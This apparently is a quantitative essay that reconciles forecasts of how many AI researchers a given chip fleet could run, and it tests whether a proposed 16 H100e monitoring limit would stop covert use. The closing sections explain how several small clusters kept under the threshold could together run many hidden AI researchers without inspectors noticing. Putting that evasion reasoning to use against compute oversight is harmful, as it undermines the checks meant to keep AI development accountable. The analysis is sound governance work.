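Epoch AI defines an H100e by the H100's 8-bit speed, 1,979 trillion operations a second. Dean multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles, which gives about 15,800 for the H100. The two definitions agree for any chip that runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, as the H100 does, so both sets of figures can go in one table.

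Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 7 million digital workers converts to 2.3 million round-the-clock equivalents, because each digital worker counts as one person working eight hours a day. Dean's 300,000 copies convert to 5.2 million, because each copy thinks at about 17 times human speed.

*Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* gives its estimate in dollars, so converting it to chips requires a price for computing. The estimate is 5,000 experts for $15 million an hour. At $2 per H100e-hour, close to what OpenAI paid in 2025, that rents 7.5 million H100e, or 1,500 per expert. Greenblatt expected hardware to improve about 1.5-fold a year. If rental prices fell that fast after 2025, an H100e-hour would cost $0.89 in 2027 and each expert would take about 3,400 H100e. The choice of price therefore changes the chip count by a factor of about two, which is small compared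 with the other gaps between the estimates.

Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Davidson started from training runs. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak, roughly the share that Davidson's figure for GPT-4 implies, does 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Dividing their training FLOP by that speed and by the length of the run gives the number of chips, assuming a run of one year for Karnofsky and Steinhardt and 115 days for Davidson. Chips usually run further below their peak during inference, so these three conversions tend to overstate how many researchers the chips could run.

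### A chip total for the 2026 agent count

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a list of its publications, gives the exact range of Li's estimate as 33 to 171 million frontier agents. Li and Bye explain the method in their summary but don't give the number of chips. We can roughly estimate that number from their figure of 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, because several groups have published how many DeepSeek agents one chip can run.

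According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once in the AA-AgentPerf benchmark. Dividing 1.9 billion by 57.5 gives 33 million GB300s. The SemiAnalysis test with 48 agents per chip implies 40 million. The news site Forkast reports 91,507 agents per megawatt, compared with Wccftech's 61,400. Forkast's figure would mean about 86 agents per chip and 22 million chips. The two reports may use different speed targets, since Nvidia describes results at both 20 and 60 tokens a second per agent.

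A GB300 equals about 2.5 H100e, so the total is between 55 million and 100 million H100e, with a middle estimate of 83 million. This total is inferred from other people's tests, but it is plausible because Dean expected the world's stock to grow by about 92 million H100e over the same three years. With 83 million H100e, Li's range is 0.4 to 2 agents per H100e.

Wccftech's figures also show that H100e can be a badly misleading unit. The older H200 counts as one H100e and ran only 1.4 agents. The GB300 counts as 2.5 H100e and ran 23 agents per H100e. Two fleets with the same H100e rating could therefore differ 16-fold in the number of agents they run, at least on this model and with software tuned for the newer chip.

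### The estimates side by side

The fifth column gives the number of AI tokens that each estimate equates with one second of human work. For most forecasters, this is the human token rate. For Epoch AI, it is the number implied by its median of 7 million workers. That number is far above human thinking speed because of the measurements on METR's tasks.

| Estimate | Headline number | H100e running the AIs | Tokens per second per H100e | Tokens per second of human work | Round-the-clock equivalents per H100e |
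|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 300,000 copies | 7,600 | 400 | 10 | 40 |
| Dean, end of 2027 | 600,000 copies | 1 million | 260 | 13.3 | 19 |
| Aschenbrenner | 100 million | 4.7 million | 29 | 1.7 | 18 |
| Dean, early 2027 | 300,000 copies | 400,000 | 170 | 13.3 | 13 |
| Epoch AI, GPT-5 | 7 million eight-hour workers | 480,000 | 460 | 94 | 4.9 |
| Karnofsky | Several hundred million | 79 million | Not used | Not used | 4 |
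| Steinhardt, model of 2030 | 1.8 million human-years | 790,000 | 19 | 8.4 | 2.3 |
| Milkweed | 8 million | 4 million | Not used | Not used | 2 |
| Li, frontier models | 33 to 171 million agents | 83 million | Not used | Not used | 0.4 to 2 |
| Davidson, "GPT-6" | 30 million copies | 75 million | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Brain method | 100,000 | 480,000 | Not used | Not used | 0.24 |
| Greenblatt | 20,000 | 7.5 million | Not used | Not used | 0.0007 |

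The row for Li counts each agent as one person, regardless of its speed. If an agent writes 35 tokens a second and a person thinks at 10 tokens a second, the figure rises to between 1.4 and 7.

Greenblatt's estimate is far from the others, which lie within a factor of about 170 of each other. That falls to 80 if we exclude the estimate for GPT-4, which couldn't do a researcher's job. The headline numbers are a poor guide to how the estimates rank per chip. For example, Dean's 300,000 and Aschenbrenner's 100 million differ by a factor of only 1.4 per chip.

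The cluster of estimates near the top is not independent confirmation. Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI end up within a factor of four of each other, but Epoch AI gets 16 times as many tokens from each H100e and needs 57 times as many for a second of human work. Either estimate could be badly wrong about both quantities and still be close to the other.

Epoch AI's uncertainty is larger than most of the differences between forecasters. Its 90% interval, from 400,000 to 300 million eight-hour workers, is equivalent to 0.28 to 208 per H100e if the number of chips stays at 480,000. This range includes every estimate above the brain method's. *Counting AGIs*, the study by the BlueDot course participants, notes that few calculations of this kind exist. Its methods for 2030 give between 0.0001 and 110 per H100e on a fleet of about 55 million. That range is wider than the range across all the forecasters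 in the table, even though it comes from a single team using one set of projections.

### Why Aschenbrenner's figure is 333 times Dean's

Aschenbrenner's 100 million is 333 times the 300,000 copies that Dean forecasts for early 2027. The gap splits into these factors:

| Difference | Aschenbrenner | Dean | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's whole fleet, H100e | 9.5 million | 7 million | × 1.35 |
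| Share running researchers | 50% | About 6% | × 8.8 |
| Human token rate, per second | 1.7 | 13.3 | × 8 |
| Tokens per second per H100e | 29 | 170 | ÷ 5.9 |
| **Gap in round-the-clock equivalents** | 83 million | 5.2 million | **16** |
| Unit of the headline | Human equivalents | Copies | × 17 |
| Rounding | 83 million to 100 million | None | × 1.2 |
| **Gap between the headlines** | 100 million | 300,000 | **333** |

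Expressing Dean's copies as human equivalents and undoing Aschenbrenner's rounding removes over half of this gap, measured in orders of magnitude. The two forecasters expect a leading company to have nearly the same number of chips, but they disagree about how to divide them and about how fast people think.

Throughput differs in the opposite direction, and by a suspiciously large amount. Dean's model has 10 trillion active parameters, so each token should take far more arithmetic than a GPT-4 Turbo token, yet Dean gets nearly six times as many tokens from each H100e. Aschenbrenner's figure is probably too low because it counts any profit OpenAI made as a cost, and Dean's is probably too high because it assumes the chips run near their theoretical limit.

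If Aschenbrenner had used Dean's share and human token rate, his estimate would have fallen from 100 million to 1.2 million, well below Dean's 5.2 million. His reputation as the most extreme forecaster therefore depends on these two inputs, neither of which concerns hardware.

### Why Aschenbrenner's figure is 5,000 times Greenblatt's

Nearly all of the gap between Aschenbrenner and Greenblatt comes from the price of an hour of research, which is $0.18 for Aschenbrenner and $3,000 for Greenblatt, a factor of about 16,700. The gap in round-the-clock equivalents per H100e is wider, a factor of about 26,000. This is because Aschenbrenner's figures imply a higher price for an H100e-hour, $3.17, so the same money buys fewer chips.

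Greenblatt's tenfold premium for the first expert-level AI accounts for one of the 4.2 orders of magnitude between the two prices. The other 3.2 arise because Greenblatt's estimate starts with a human salary, which is 1,700 times Aschenbrenner's price for an AI researcher.

A salary reflects what a company would pay for research, so it is a reasonable guide to when the company will start replacing people, but it is a poor guide to how much computing the work takes. The measured costs of longer tasks fall between the two forecasters' prices. In METR's NanoGPT speedrun, the model itself cost $15 to $125 for each human-hour of progress, which is closer to Greenblatt's price than to Aschenbrenner's on a logarithmic scale.

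### The assumptions ranked by size

The next table ranks the assumptions by how far the published values are apart.

| Assumption | Lowest and highest values | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an hour of expert research | $0.18 and $3,000 | 16,700 | 4.2 |
| Tokens per second per H100e | 4 and 460 | 115 | 2.1 |
| Length of text the model works with (128,000 or 8,000 tokens) | World output of 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second | 40 | 1.6 |
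| Copies or human equivalents (Dean, early 2027) | 300,000 and 5.2 million | 17 | 1.2 |
| Share of chips running researchers | 6% and 100% | 17 | 1.2 |
| Type of chip, for the same H100e | H200 and GB300 | 16 | 1.2 |
| Human token rate | 1.7 and 13.3 a second | 8 | 0.9 |
| Hours in a working week | 168 and 40 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Price of an H100e-hour | $1.43 and $3.17 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

Several rows overlap, so multiplying their factors together would overstate the total. For example, long texts and older chips both lower the number of tokens per H100e, and the compute needed for an hour of research depends on the human token rate if a forecaster uses one.

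The top row would stay near the top even without Greenblatt's estimate. Aschenbrenner allows 6,000 tokens for an hour of human work, while GPT-5 used up to 1 million on METR's software tasks, or 167 times as many. Measuring how much compute finished research takes would improve these forecasts more than refining the chip count, which now accounts for less of the difference between them than almost any other input.

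Two rows are matters of definition, because a reader can convert copies to human equivalents, or full-time workers to round-the-clock ones, without learning anything new about AI. A company will decide the share of chips and can change it within weeks. The remaining rows are measurable facts.

### Chips for 1,000 researchers

Inverting the rates gives the number of chips that could do the thinking of 1,000 researchers working day and night, or of about 4,200 people working full-time. The last column uses Dean's estimate that owning one H100e cost $25,000 in 2025, including servers and networking but not the data centre's power and cooling.

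| Estimate | H100e for 1,000 round-the-clock researchers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dean, end of 2027 | 52 | $1.3 million |
| Aschenbrenner | 57 | $1.4 million |
| Dean, early 2027 | 77 | $1.9 million |
| Epoch AI, GPT-5 | 210 | $5 million |
| Steinhardt, model of 2030 | 440 | $11 million |
| Li, frontier models | 490 to 2,500 | $12 million to $63 million |
| Davidson, "GPT-6" | 2,500 | $63 million |
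| Brain method | 4,100 | $100 million |
| Greenblatt | 1.5 million | $38 billion |

A small company could buy the chips at the low end of the range. At the high end, 1,000 researchers would need nearly all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts at about 1.7 million H100e.

The chip counts for Epoch AI and Li are more likely to be too low than too high, because a model that can replace a researcher may need more computing per token than today's models, more tokens per task, or both.

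### The minimum set by memory

The smallest counts in the table are averages over large fleets. They don't apply to a small fleet, because its chips have to hold all of the model's parameters before they can run even one AI researcher.

Dean's model of early 2027 takes up 5 TB at 4 bits per parameter. He assumes an average of 90 GB of memory per H100, so the parameters alone fill 56 H100s. If those chips run only one copy, they can read the model and its 25 GB cache about 40 times a second. That copy thinks three times as fast as a person, so each human equivalent takes nearly 19 H100s. By contrast, Dean's fleet runs 13 human equivalents per H100e.

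Further copies need much less memory, because they share the same parameters. To match 1,000 people at 13.3 tokens a second each, the cluster must write 13,300 tokens a second, which takes 333 copies at 40 tokens a second each. Their caches need another 8.3 TB. The total of 13.3 TB fits on 148 H100s.

The computation required raises the cluster's chip count again, to about 205. At 2 × 10^13 FLOP per token, generating 13,300 tokens a second takes 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP per second, and an H100 running at 65% of its 8-bit peak does 1.3 × 10^15. Dean's average suggests 77 because his inference chip has twice the bandwidth and nearly twice the memory of an H100 per H100e, and can also calculate with 4-bit numbers.

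In this example, running the first AI researcher takes 56 chips, but adding the thousandth takes only a fraction of a chip. A limit that allowed too few chips to hold the model in memory would therefore prevent far more research than the averages imply, while a limit just above that level would allow dozens of researchers to run at once.

The minimum also falls as models shrink. Dean expects the best model at the end of 2027 to have 2 trillion parameters, which would take up 1 TB and fit on 12 H100s.

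### Chips for experiments

In Dean's forecast, the leading company uses 14% of its computing power for experiments and 6% for research agents in early 2027, or more than two chips for experiments for each chip that runs agents. By the end of the year, experiments take 35%, or nearly six chips for each one that runs agents. At those ratios, 1,000 researchers need about 260 H100e in early 2027 and 350 at the end of the year, including the chips for experiments. Running the agents alone takes 77 and 52.

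Even that is low by present standards. OpenAI had roughly 900,000 H100e for research and development at the end of 2025. If its research organisation has 2,000 people, that is about 450 H100e per person. At that ratio, a thousand AI researchers would need 450,000 H100e, thousands of times what they would need for thinking by the estimates near the top of the table. By Greenblatt's figures, thinking would still take over three times as many chips as experiments.

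The uncertainty about experiments therefore matters most if AI researchers take little compute to run. Nearly all of a laboratory's chips would then be running experiments, so knowing the number of AI researchers would help little in estimating how many chips it needs.

Aschenbrenner, who expected AI researchers to need less computing, reports that colleagues at AI labs agreed that careful work could cut the computing for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. Even after such a cut, OpenAI's ratio would be 45,000 to 150,000 H100e per thousand researchers.

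### A limit of 16 H100e

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed an international agreement that would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100e. Such a limit is mainly a way to prevent secret large training runs. Whether it would also prevent someone from secretly running AI researchers depends heavily on which estimate is right.

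At Aschenbrenner's rate, 16 H100e could run about 280 round-the-clock researchers, comparable to his figure of a few hundred research staff at a leading lab. Epoch AI's rate gives 78, and the brain method's gives four. At Greenblatt's rate, the cluster could do about a hundredth of one expert's work, and running a single expert would take 94 times the 16 H100e limit.

Memory limits lower the first of these numbers considerably. Sixteen H100s hold 1.44 TB, so Dean's model of early 2027 wouldn't fit. His 2-trillion-parameter model of late 2027 would, with 440 GB left for caches. If each cache still takes 25 GB, the cluster can run 17 copies at about 40 tokens a second, which together match about 50 people working around the clock. Dean's average for that date would give 310. But in his scenario the model is by then far better than any human researcher, so 50 might be plenty.

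The type of chip matters as well. Sixteen H200s would run about 22 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, going by the AgentPerf results. Six B300s, which count as 15 H100e, would run nearly 290 if each chip ran 48, the rate SemiAnalysis measured on an eight-chip server. Both clusters would be legal under the same rule. The limit would at least rule out a full rack of 72 GB300s, which counts as 180 H100e and is the hardware that serves large models most efficiently.

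Small clusters could also work together. Training a large model requires fast links between chips, but research agents can exchange text and code over an ordinary internet connection. Ten hidden clusters of 16 H100e each could therefore run ten times as many AI researchers as one cluster, though they would be nearly useless for training a model together. Inspectors would have to look for groups of small clusters as well as single large ones.

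Sixteen H100e are very few chips for experiments, which would limit what the hidden researchers could achieve. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a year and a half to repeat GPT-3's training run and roughly 150 years to repeat GPT-4's, even if none of them were used to run the researchers. The researchers could still do useful small-scale work. Aschenbrenner points out that Google's researchers trained the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, on eight chips in a few days. Each attempt in the NanoGPT speedrun takes under two minutes on eight H100s.

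James Bradbury, a friend of Aschenbrenner's, pointed to academia as real-world evidence on this question. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the frontier, which he attributed to a lack of computing power. If he is right, a few hundred AI researchers on a hidden cluster would have the same trouble. Aschenbrenner replied that most academics had been working on other problems and didn't know what the labs had learned from their own training runs. His reply weakens the case for a low limit where it matters most, because a model stolen from a leading lab could well know what the academics didn't.

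A very large group of AI researchers may also accomplish less than its size suggests. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that progress with millions of virtual researchers may depend on how well they can divide their work and combine the results. A group of 50 or 300 would have much less trouble with this than one of 100 million. Judging a hidden cluster by its share of the world's AI researchers would therefore understate what it could do.

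The limit looks safest under Greenblatt's estimate, but only for a while. The cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. Dean estimates that cheaper chips account for perhaps 1.4-fold of that, and a limit in H100e already accounts for gains in arithmetic speed. The rest is a ninefold yearly fall in the number of H100e needed for the same work. If this continued, an expert that took 1,500 H100e at first would need only 16 about two years later, and regulators would have to divide the limit by nine every year to keep it equally strict.
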